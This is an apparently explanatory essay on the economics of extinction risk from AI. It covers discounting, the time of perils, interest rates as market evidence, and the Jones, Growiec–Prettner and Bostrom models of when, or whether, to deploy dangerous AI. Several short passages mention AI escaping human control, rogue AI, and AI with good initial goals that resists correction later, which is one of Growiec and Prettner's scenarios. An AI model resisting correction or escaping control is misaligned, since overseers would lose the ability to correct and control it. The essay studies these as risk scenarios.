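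Thorstad tries several ways to get a larger value out of the model. If the action removed all risk for the next ten centuries, it would be worth 10v. Removing a tenth of the risk in every century would be worth about 0.56v at p = 20%, and even removing nine-tenths would be worth only 45v. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable helps more, but mainly when risk is low. If the Nth century is N² times as valuable as this one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5v at p = 20% and nearly 50,000v at p = 0.2%.

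Reducing risk still has a large value on this result, because v is a whole century of the world's welfare. Removing 1% of this century's risk is worth as much as a year of life for everybody on Earth. But the simple model does undermine the claim that even minute reductions are overwhelmingly important, because removing one trillionth of the risk would be worth about ten months of one person's life.

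### If the danger is temporary

Thorstad finds one assumption that restores a very large value, which is that extinction risk is high now and will later fall to a very low level for good. This is the time of perils hypothesis, and Thorstad traces it to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Let the perilous period last N centuries, including this one, with risk p in each, and let the risk afterward be q per century. A safe future is worth v(1 − q)/q. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

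fv[1 − (1 − p)^N] + fp(1 − p)^(N−1) · v(1 − q)/q

The first term covers welfare during the dangerous period and can never exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. With p at 20% and f at one tenth, it produces these values, against 0.1v in the simple model:

| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
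|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The dangerous period has to be short, and the risk after it has to be very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same risk every day for a year. Both can expect a long life if they survive. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

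Pure time preference changes these results drastically. The next table again shows the effect of removing a tenth of this century's risk, but with this century given full weight and later centuries discounted at ρ.

| Pure time preference | 20% risk in every century | 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10v | 16v |
| 0.1% a year | 0.07v | 0.17v |
| 1% a year | 0.03v | 0.03v |

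Whether the danger is temporary matters enormously at ρ = 0 but hardly at all at 1%, because the safe centuries then come too late to count for much. Even a ρ of 0.1% removes about 99% of the value that the time of perils hypothesis adds at ρ = 0. The debate over this hypothesis is therefore mostly among people who already accept a rate of zero or very close to it.

Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis is true. If new technology has made the world dangerous, more powerful technology may make it more so. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds no account of how wisdom would cut risk by the necessary factor of hundreds. He gives the example of merging all countries into a single decision-maker. India and China each hold more than 15% of the world's population, so the merger would multiply the number of people that either government has reason to protect by less than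 seven. For a country with 5% of the world's population, the factor would still be only twenty. He thinks the best argument for the hypothesis is that richer societies will buy more safety, but he isn't convinced by that either.

He mentions advanced AI only in a footnote, as a possible end to the perilous period that he lacks the space to discuss. In the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, a reader posting as Larks objects that AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another commenter, Wei Dai, argues that a civilisation that has developed nearly every feasible technology could build defences against all known dangers and would have no new inventions to fear. Risk would stay high only if some threat had no affordable defence, and Dai puts the chance of that at perhaps 20%. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer who works in AI, replies to the optimists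 that AI systems might escape human control in any century, for as long as they are much more capable than people.

There are broader reasons to expect the danger to last. Old threats such as nuclear weapons don't go away, research keeps producing new ones, and falling costs put dangerous tools into more hands. An AI system that is safe at first may also become unsafe later. But cheap detection of pathogens and settlements far apart in space would make it harder for one disaster to reach everyone, and states could enforce treaties with AI systems that all of them had inspected. A new rogue AI would also face a huge number of established systems working against it. These views imply very different expected futures. A lasting hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year gives an expected future of 10,000 years, while 1 in a million per century gives 100 million years.

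Nobody can settle this today, but the planner doesn't need to. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01% per century, and an 80% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for ever. The expected value of removing a tenth of this century's risk is 0.2 × 160v + 0.8 × 0.1v, or about 32v. To bring that value close to the simple model's 0.1v, a sceptic has to be nearly certain that no such safe period will come. Thorstad's doubts seem strong enough to lower the probability of a safe future, but not to bring it anywhere near zero. The 32v does assume that the action prevents extinction outright, since delaying the same catastrophe by ten years would gain only those ten years. Muñoz Morán's report for the research group Rethink Priorities extends the model to cover effects that fade and more complicated patterns of risk.

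### Averaging over unknown rates

The economist Martin Weitzman had applied the same kind of averaging to discount rates. Suppose a planner thinks that the right rate for the whole future is either 1% or 7%, with even odds. Weitzman argued that the planner should average the discount factors, meaning what a future dollar is worth today, rather than the rates. At 1%, $1,000 due in 100 years is worth $368 today, and at 7% it is worth 91 cents, so the average is about $184. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give $18.

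The single yearly rate R that leads to the same answer satisfies

e^(−Rt) = ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.07t)

If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the constant rate that gives the same expected present value is about 3.6% over 10 years, 1.7% over 100 and 1.2% over 400. The 7% case matters over short horizons, but over long ones it makes a future dollar almost worthless today and so adds almost nothing to the average present value. Nearly all of that average then comes from the 1% case, and its 50% probability only halves its contribution, however long the horizon.

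The decline in the effective discount rate depends on the uncertainty being permanent. If a new coin toss each year set the rate at either 1% or 7%, the high and low rates would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would stay just below 4% at every horizon.

For hazards, averaging follows directly from the rules of probability. Suppose the annual extinction hazard is constant and equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. The expected future is then half of 100 years plus half of 100,000, or about 50,000 years. Using the average hazard of roughly 0.5% would give 200 years. Survival is also evidence about which hazard is the true one. After 500 years without extinction, the probability of the 1% hazard would have fallen from 50% to below 1%.

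This does not by itself overturn Thorstad's result. If the hazard in each case stays the same forever, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv in both, and therefore fv on average. The long expected future matters when today's danger is separate from the long-run hazard. Suppose a new technology brings a one-time risk of extinction, and a safety measure lowers that risk by one percentage point. The measure is worth 500 years of the world's welfare if the expected future afterward is 50,000 years, but only two years' worth if it is 200 years.

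### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

Weitzman had justified his rule for money only by intuition, and Christian Gollier showed that an equally natural intuition leads to the opposite rule. Weitzman converted a project's payoff into today's dollars. Gollier converted its cost into future dollars, by asking what the money would have earned elsewhere. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to $2.72 at 1% and to $1,097 at 7%. The average is $550, so a project that costs a dollar today would have to pay at least $550 to be worthwhile, compared with only $5.42 under Weitzman's method.

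| Horizon | Rate from averaging present values | Rate from averaging future values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| 100 years | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 400 years | 1.2% | 6.8% |

Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the puzzle together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* They imagine a planner who must accept or reject a small project just before learning the return on capital, which then stays the same forever. Neither simple average accounts for how rich people will be at each possible return. Once the planner measures gains and losses by their effect on welfare, both methods give the same rate.

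For example, when γ = 1, people consume the same amount today whether capital earns 1% or 7%, so a dollar today is equally valuable in both cases and Weitzman's plain average is correct. After 100 years, though, people in the 7% world are about 403 times as rich as those in the 1% world, so an extra dollar benefits them 1/403 as much. Gollier's average must therefore give the 1% world 403 times the weight of the 7% world. The weighted average of $2.72 and $1,097 is $5.42, the same as Weitzman's method gives. With other values of γ the probabilities need a further adjustment, but the rate still falls over time toward its lowest possible value.

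The proof covers uncertainty about facts, such as the productivity of capital. Weitzman also averaged the opinions of 2,160 economists, and some of their disagreement was surely ethical. It is much less clear that a planner should average moral views this way, because no later observation will reveal whether ρ was zero, and the lowest rate that any respondent defends would determine the discount rate for the distant future.

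### Official discount schedules

Britain adopted declining rates in 2003. HM Treasury uses 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, and since 2018 it has limited the whole calculation to 125 years. In June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% for the same periods, and a separate analysis of welfare for anything beyond 125 years. The Treasury has since said it will cut the main rate to 3%, according to WDEZ, and promised full details at the budget on 28 October 2026.

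Freeman and Groom's schedule also falls less steeply than the old one, which relied on historical American interest rates. They used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs in growth were too short-lived to justify much of a decline. The decline comes from the possibility that growth will settle at a permanently different level, as in Weitzman's argument. The schedule falls by 0.75 percentage points over a century and little after that.

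Freeman and Groom also reinterpret the 1% that the Treasury adds for catastrophic risk. The current allowance mixes the risk of extinction, the risk that individuals die and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts. They keep the 1% but treat it as a premium for projects that pay off most when the economy is doing well. For projects that pay off most in a disaster, such as pandemic preparedness, they would replace it with a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, giving a starting rate of 1.5%. The rate is lower because an extra pound is worth more to people whom a disaster has made poor. This is a sensible way to value protection against catastrophes that leave survivors, but it can't value the prevention of extinction.

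The United States uses constant rates and has recently raised them. The 2023 version of Circular A-4, the federal guide to analysing regulations, set a uniform rate of 2%. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked that version and restored the 2003 one, which has rates of 7% for investment and 3% for consumption. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the office that reviews federal regulations, uses 7% to compare costs that arise in different years. In April 2025 the White House budget director also restored the 1992 guidance on the costs and benefits of federal programmes (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

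The effect of these choices on a loss of 1 million (in pounds or dollars) a century from now is large:

| Rule | Value today |
|---|---|
| UK schedule since 2018 | 51,000 |
| Freeman and Groom's schedule | 78,000 |
| US, 2023 guidance at 2% | 138,000 |
| US, reinstated guidance at 3% | 52,000 |
| US, reinstated guidance at 7% | 1,200 |

Cropper, Freeman and colleagues have examined whether the United States should adopt a declining schedule of discount rates, as Britain and France have done. If there is any real chance that the right long-run rate is 3%, Weitzman's argument gives a strong reason not to use 7% for effects a century away. An agency can show how much the choice matters by presenting results at both rates, but a simple average of the two rates would undervalue the distant future.

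### Interest rates as evidence about AI

*AGI and the EMH* (2023), by the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, argues that if r = ρ + h + γg describes how people save, interest rates should reflect the future they expect. Transformative AI means AI able to change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If people expect it to make them rich or kill them, they have less reason to save now. They would then lend less and want to borrow more, so real interest rates (interest after inflation) should rise. Long-term real rates were low, so the paper concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

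Freeman and Groom's inputs for Britain give a risk-free rate of just under 1.9%. If growth rose from 1.5% to 10%, the rate would rise to 12.5%. With ordinary growth and a 5% yearly hazard of extinction, it would be almost 7%. But in June 2026 they found that inflation-linked British government bonds paid a real return of 1.7% over 10 years, 2.2% over 30 and 2% over 40, which looks consistent with ordinary growth.

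But low long-term rates are weaker evidence than this comparison suggests, for the reason Weitzman identified. A bond's price reflects an average of discount factors. Suppose AI has a probability x of either making everyone so rich that the bond's payment hardly matters or killing everyone before the bond pays. At worst, these outcomes add nothing to what people will pay for the bond today, so its price falls by at most a fraction x. Over T years, that raises the yearly return by at most −ln(1 − x)/T. A 20% probability adds at most 0.7 percentage points to a 30-year rate, and a 50% probability adds at most 2.3.

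To infer x, an observer also has to know what the rate would have been without AI. If it would have been 1.9%, a 30-year return of 2.2% means the probability could be about 9%. If it would have been 1%, the probability could be 30%. Economists don't know that baseline to within a percentage point. Freeman and Groom report that government bond purchases and other special factors had pushed real returns well away from the Treasury's rate in recent years, so their move back to about 2% need not reflect any change in expected growth. Bond prices are better evidence against an imminent transformation than against a later one, because the same 20% probability could add up to 2.2 percentage points to a 10-year rate.

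Fear of AI can also lower interest rates. People who expect to lose their jobs save more, and Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point from their risk-free rate for the possibility of severe economic disasters. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term American bond yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Rising expectations of explosive growth or extinction should have raised yields instead. The releases may have disappointed investors who had expected more, or made extreme outcomes seem less likely.

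Investors may also be wrong. Someone who expects a growth boom to push interest rates much higher can, in principle, profit by selling long-term bonds short, which moves prices toward the informed view. This works badly for someone who expects extinction, because no one would be alive to collect the profit. At most, they can borrow and spend the money beforehand, and few lenders will finance that on a large scale.

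Even if markets predicted extinction well, a government should not discount at the market interest rate when it decides how much to spend on safety. If investors came to fear extinction more, h would rise, and interest rates would rise with it. A government that discounted at the higher rate would then give less weight to the future its safety spending could protect, even though the danger had grown.

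## How much extinction risk to accept for faster growth

Jones uses a model of a yearly hazard to work out how long to run a dangerous AI before switching it off, and a model of a one-time risk to work out whether to launch it at all. In both, he again values a year of life today at six times average consumption.

### Running a dangerous AI for a limited time

The AI in the switch-off model raises consumption at rate g for T years, with an extinction hazard of h a year. To keep the algebra simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−hT), and survivors then consume c = c₀e^(gT) for ever. With a constant population N, expected welfare is

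E[V] = e^(−hT) · N · u(c)/ρ

Running the AI slightly longer raises everyone's consumption for ever, at a rate worth g · c · u′(c) in yearly welfare. It also adds a risk, at rate h, of losing yearly welfare u(c) for ever. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

h · u(c) · N/ρ = g · c · u′(c) · N/ρ

Because the gain and the loss are both permanent, N/ρ multiplies both sides and cancels. A patient planner and an impatient one stop on the same day. Writing v(c) = u(c)/(c · u′(c)) for the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, the rule becomes

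v(c) = g/h

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly extinction risk, the planner runs the AI until v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, rises from six today to ten. With log utility (γ = 1), v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so people have to become 55 times richer before the planner stops. With γ = 2, v is 7c/c₀ − 1, where c₀ is today's consumption, and it reaches ten when consumption has risen 57%.

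| Curvature γ | Rise in consumption | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

A planner with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in exchange for a roughly 54-fold increase in income per person. That is three times the increase in the United States since 1870, which was about 18-fold.

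If the hazard is 2% instead of 1%, g/h is 5. That is less than the value of a year of life today, which is 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. The break-even hazard is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. It is the same for every γ because Jones fits each version of the model to the same value of life today.

Poorer people would take larger risks. At γ = 2, someone with half the average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption and would accept any hazard below 4% a year. Someone with twice the average would refuse any hazard above 0.8% a year. Jones is concerned that the entrepreneurs building AI may also tolerate more risk than the average person, according to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

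The cancelling of ρ depends on there being no growth without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, lets consumption grow at 2% a year after the AI is switched off, and spreads the risk over time. With γ just above 1, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15 in one case. For log utility, the stopping rule in this version works out as

v(c) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/h

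where g₀ is ordinary growth. Extinction now also destroys the growth that would have happened anyway, and that loss is larger for a planner who cares more about later generations. At 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the AI should run for 16 years if ρ is 5%, for 10 years if ρ is 2%, and not at all if ρ is 1%. With γ = 2, the planner would not start unless ρ were above 7%.

### Launching once or never

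In the launch model, the AI kills everyone immediately with probability p. Otherwise it permanently raises growth and may also reduce the death rate. Population grows at the birth rate b minus the death rate m, so the weight on each future year, counting both discounting and the number of people, falls at the effective rate

D = ρ − b + m

For γ above 1, and with today's consumption set to 1, the total welfare of the future per person now alive is

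V = ū/D − 1/[(γ − 1)(D + (γ − 1)g)]

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at the ceiling ū from the start. The second is how far people fall short of it, which faster growth reduces. The planner launches if (1 − p) times V with AI is greater than V without it, so the highest acceptable risk is

p* = 1 − V(without AI)/V(with AI)

Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and the death rate at 1%, which makes D 2%, and assumes 2% growth without AI. At γ = 2 the ceiling is 7, and the future without AI is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. At 10% growth it is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. These are the cutoffs for other cases:

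| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds so little at γ = 2 because people already have 6 of the 7 possible units of welfare. Even if consumption would otherwise never rise again, a planner would accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction to gain the last unit. Ordinary growth will deliver much of that unit anyway, which halves the cutoff to 7.1%. With γ at 1 or below, welfare has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ.

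The height of the ceiling is a guess, though. Jones infers it from what Americans pay for safety today and applies it to people with at least fifty times their income. Houlden reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who notes that a rich person a thousand years ago could not buy modern medicine at any price. New products may raise the ceiling. If AI raised it from 7 to 8, the cutoff with infinite consumption would rise from 7.1% to about 19%.

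Unlike extra consumption, extra years of life do not lose value as people grow richer, and Jones describes them as being "in the same units" as extinction risk. Halving the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI if AI could cure the cancer. This is why the cutoff at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%, far more than any amount of consumption could raise it. The conclusion holds only if AI delivers the medical progress and safer means could not.

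### The effect of discounting less

A lower ρ gives more weight to everything extinction would destroy, but it doesn't always make the planner more cautious. Jones reduces ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which means cutting ρ from 2% to 0.55% if the birth rate is 1%. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves it.

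The cutoff falls because people would eventually come close to the ceiling even at 2% growth, so AI only gets them there sooner. That gain is temporary, while extinction is a permanent loss, which a patient planner weighs more heavily. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff.

The rise to 91% comes mostly from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant when the death rate falls, so the population grows by an extra 0.5% a year forever. With a 1% birth rate, half the welfare in the planner's total arrives more than 1,400 years from now, when there would be about a thousand times as many people as today. The effective discount rate is 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it, which makes the future with AI look more than eleven times as valuable.

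Jones argues that the fixed birth rate is not essential, and gives an example with a fixed number of births instead. If N people are born each year and each lives for L years, total welfare per year is N · L · u(c) once the population has settled. Doubling L doubles the total, so a planner who does not discount would accept a risk of up to 50%. But 50% is well below 91%, and the number of births could change too. The next table compares three things that could happen to births when AI halves the death rate, with γ = 2 and infinite consumption as before, and with births equal to deaths in the absence of AI.

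| Response of births | ρ = 2% | ρ = 0.55% | ρ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth rate stays at 1%, so population grows for ever | 30% | 91% | Any risk short of certainty |
| Number of births stays the same, so population doubles | 23% | 34% | 50% |
| Births fall as much as deaths, so population stays the same | 7% | 3% | 0% |

The reversal still occurs if the number of births is fixed, but it is much milder, and it disappears if population stays the same. A planner who only adds up welfare values one person living for 200 years the same as two people living for 100 years each, so longer lives count as a gain only if they increase the number of people alive.

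People now alive would see this differently, since they would live the extra century themselves. For a planner who counts only them, b is zero and D is ρ + m. With 10% growth and γ = 2, lowering ρ from 1% to 0 then reduces the cutoff from 4.9% to 3.5% without medical gains and raises it from 29% to 52% with them. So on a person-affecting view, mortality gains can justify large risks even if the population never grows.

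Houlden describes a version of Jones's model that separates people's discounting of their own lives from the planner's discounting of later generations. If people discount their own future at 1% a year and consumption is at the ceiling, a lifetime is worth ū/(1% + m), where m is the death rate. Halving a 1% death rate then makes each life a third more valuable, so the cutoff for acceptable risk is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. The planner's rate cancels again, because every generation gets the same proportional gain and faces the same loss. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also gives 25% as an acceptable risk for halving mortality, even if the social discount rate falls to zero. This is more believable than 91%, though it still counts the extra people that longer lives bring.

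### If extinction comes later

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy and three ways extinction could follow. The AI may have the wrong goals and kill everyone at once. It may start with good goals but resist correction when circumstances change, so that extinction comes decades later. Or the yearly risk of extinction may rise with consumption up to some maximum. Growth is 1.75% a year without AI and between 5% and 40% with it. The table gives the highest risks the planner would accept at 30% growth.

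| ρ | Immediate extinction, γ = 1 | Immediate extinction, γ = 1.5 | Extinction after 50 years, γ = 1.5 | Maximum yearly hazard, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.35% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their results show this for log utility, where welfare keeps rising with consumption and the distant gains from fast growth are very large. At γ = 1.5 and 2, greater patience mostly lowers the acceptable risk. Jones's launch model gives a similar pattern. With 10% growth and no medical gains, lowering D from 2% to 0.55% raises the cutoff from 36% to 60% under log utility but reduces it from 4.9% to 2.4% at γ = 2.

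When the danger comes later, patience makes the planner more cautious even under log utility. In another scenario, extinction is certain and only its date varies. With 30% growth and log utility, the planner accepts the AI only if extinction is at least 42 years away at ρ = 3%, or 267 years away at ρ = 0.2%. At γ = 1.5, these minimums rise to 196 and 3,567 years, respectively. With no discounting, the planner would reject the AI however late extinction came, because an endless future is worth infinitely more than a finite one.

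Growiec and Prettner's finding that the acceptable risk falls as ρ falls is more trustworthy than the very small risks they report for γ above 1. They set welfare to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their log-utility results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 years at γ = 2. Nobody pays anything close to those rates for safety. If a year of life were instead worth six years of consumption, which is Jones's figure, the acceptable immediate risk at γ = 1.5 and ρ = 3% would be about 16% rather than 0.28%. (One passage in the paper misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%.) The acceptable risk would still fall with ρ, to about 4% at ρ = 0.2%.

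### What the cutoffs leave out

These models treat extinction as no worse than everyone's separate deaths plus the loss of whatever later people the planner counts. Growiec and Prettner doubt that people see it that way. They cite evolutionary work suggesting that natural selection should produce a stronger aversion to shared risks than to separate ones. They propose raising ρ to account for any extra social concern about extinction. That can't work for an immediate risk, because a higher ρ makes the lost future less important, and in their own results at γ = 2 it usually makes the planner accept slightly more risk. A direct penalty on extinction would be better. If extinction were twice as bad as the models assume, every cutoff would halve, with the 4.9% falling to 2.4% and the 29% to about 15%.

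In a LessWrong discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, one commenter complains that the paper greatly overvalues risky options because it ignores the vast future in space that humanity would lose by going extinct. This objection is strong if humanity could reach that future without dangerous AI, but if only such an AI could make it possible, the vast future is also a reason to take the risk. The same commenter asks whether self-copying digital people would count. If they do, fast growth could raise the number of lives as well as consumption, and the ceiling on each person's welfare would no longer limit total welfare.

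Jones's models also assume that life without AI carries no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to this assumption wherever it appears in the literature, since dangerous technologies already exist and further progress might make them safer. Suppose humanity already faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction that AI would end. With 10% growth, γ = 2 and no medical gains, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 9.6% at D = 2%, and from 2.4% to 18% at D = 0.55%. Discounting less leads this planner to accept more risk, just as it does when AI lengthens lives, because the benefit of removing a lasting danger keeps accumulating. If AI instead added a permanent 0.1% yearly hazard to an otherwise safe world, that hazard alone would cancel nearly all the benefit of 10% growth at D = 2%.

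The launch model also lets the planner choose only between launching now and never launching. Jones notes that waiting may be better if safety work can lower the risk, and that the cutoffs apply once the risk can't fall any further. Houlden adds a six-month pause that reduces the yearly hazard from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with 30% growth once the AI is running. The pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either ρ is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and in the other cases it lowers it by around 0.4%. Houlden also calculated the best length of pause and at first found that few cases justified any pause. In August 2025, he reported that his code had settled on local optima and missed better solutions. The corrected code finds cases in which pausing is best, so his original results are not good evidence against waiting.

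## When to deploy a dangerous technology

A planner who can delay a launch must decide when to launch as well as whether to. Another year of safety work may lower the risk of catastrophe, but people will die during that year, and everyone else will get the benefits later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs this tradeoff for AI that far exceeds human abilities. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only people alive today, and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

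### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. He prefers the surgery comparison because, without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die.

In his first model, the only options are to launch immediately or never. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy when

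(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The 97% figure depends on giving a year of life many centuries from now as much weight as next year. With a discount rate ρ and a constant death rate m, the discounted length of a life is 1/(ρ + m). The cutoff falls to 69% at ρ = 1% and to 44% at ρ = 3%. Risk aversion about the length of one's life has a smaller effect. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. Living 35 times as long is then only about 14 times as good, which lowers the undiscounted cutoff from 97% to 93%.

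### Whether to wait another year

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. A successful launch gives each living person a future worth

C = q₁/(ρ + m₁)

Launching now is therefore worth (1 − p)C in expectation. Waiting changes this in three ways, each measured per year:

- People gain q₀ from living their ordinary lives.
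- They lose (ρ + m₀)(1 − p)C, because some die before the launch and the others get its benefits later.
- They gain C times the yearly fall in p, because the launch is more likely to succeed.

Dividing everything by C gives a rule for when to keep waiting:

yearly fall in p > (ρ + m₀)(1 − p) − (q₀/q₁)(ρ + m₁)

With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and a current risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is falling by more than the following amounts, in percentage points a year:

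| Quality of life after launch | ρ = 0 | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Twice as good | 2.0 | 2.9 |

A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced for its next training run, would pass the undiscounted test if it lowered the risk by about 0.2 points.

Discounting delays the launch if life afterward is only longer, but hastens it if life is also twice as good. A higher ρ makes postponing the benefits worse, which favours launching. It also reduces the value of the added centuries relative to the years people would have lived anyway, which favours waiting. For each extra point of ρ, the first effect raises the threshold by 1 − p and the second lowers it by q₀/q₁, so they cancel when q₀/q₁ = 1 − p. At a 20% risk, a higher ρ favours an earlier launch if life afterward would be more than 1.25 times as good as it is today.

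Bostrom first assumes that safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. The yearly fall in p is then largest at the start, and the planner launches once it drops to the threshold. With no discounting and no change in quality of life, his formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk today | 1% of remaining risk removed a year | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
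| 5% | none | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting gains little if progress is very slow and the work is soon done if it is very fast. The risk at the best launch date may still be high. If the risk starts at 50% and 5% of the remaining risk is removed each year, it is best to launch after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%. Average life expectancy is then 774 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately.

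With discounting at 3%, the 9.4-year wait in the table becomes 11.3 years if quality of life stays the same, 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good, and 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good. Even an infinitely good future would justify waiting 3.6 years, because the planner also wants to make sure of reaching it. In Bostrom's results, risk aversion lengthens many of the waits but does not change the overall pattern.

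### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety work is unlikely to progress at a steady rate. Bostrom therefore separates the time before a superintelligent system is ready from any pause between that point and full deployment. He expects moderate progress in the first period, because researchers have to work with weaker systems. Once the superintelligent system exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He assumes progress will then be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that as the easier problems run out.

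Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, 15% three months later and 12% a year after that, and safety work then removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. With no discounting and no change in quality of life, the planner should pause for 15 months and then launch, because another year of work would lower the risk by 0.6 points, well below the threshold of about 2. With discounting at ρ = 3% and life twice as good after launch, the planner would pause for about six months.

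Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly, then being prepared to slow down before deploying it fully, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When his planner can also choose the speed of development, the best plan is often to speed up the first period and pause in the second, when safety work achieves more per month.

Pausing once the system exists is easier to defend than hurrying to build it, because the case for pausing requires only that safety work be productive at that stage. The case for hurrying also requires that earlier safety work be much less productive. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect this, but no measurements. A planner who hurries must also be able to pause later, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. He does not think his models alone support any particular policy.

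Better medicine would weaken the case for hurrying. If other treatments had already cut the death rate to 1/1,400, a planner with ρ = 0 who expected no improvement in quality of life would wait for any reduction in risk. At ρ = 3% and with life twice as good after launch, the planner would wait only if the risk were falling by more than 0.9 percentage points a year, because people would be impatient for a better life even if hardly anyone was dying. Bostrom thinks that near-superintelligent systems are unlikely to lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need trials and time to spread. Narrower AI and ordinary research might still lower them if superintelligence is decades away.

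The average also hides large differences between people. With a 20% launch risk, no discounting and no change in quality of life, someone with ten years to live should want to launch unless the risk is falling by more than 7.9 percentage points a year. For someone with 60 years left, the threshold is 1.3 points. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because sick, old and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. He considers the opposite view, that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life, but suspects that this view reflects the poor health of old age, which superintelligence might cure.

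### If future generations count

The same rule can represent an impersonal view. The planner now cares about humanity's survival instead of each living person's, so the yearly hazard of extinction from other causes takes the place of m₀. Suppose that this hazard is 0.1%, that a successful launch would end it, and that the future after launch would be so much better that q₀/q₁ is close to zero. The rule reduces to

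yearly fall in p > (ρ + h)(1 − p)

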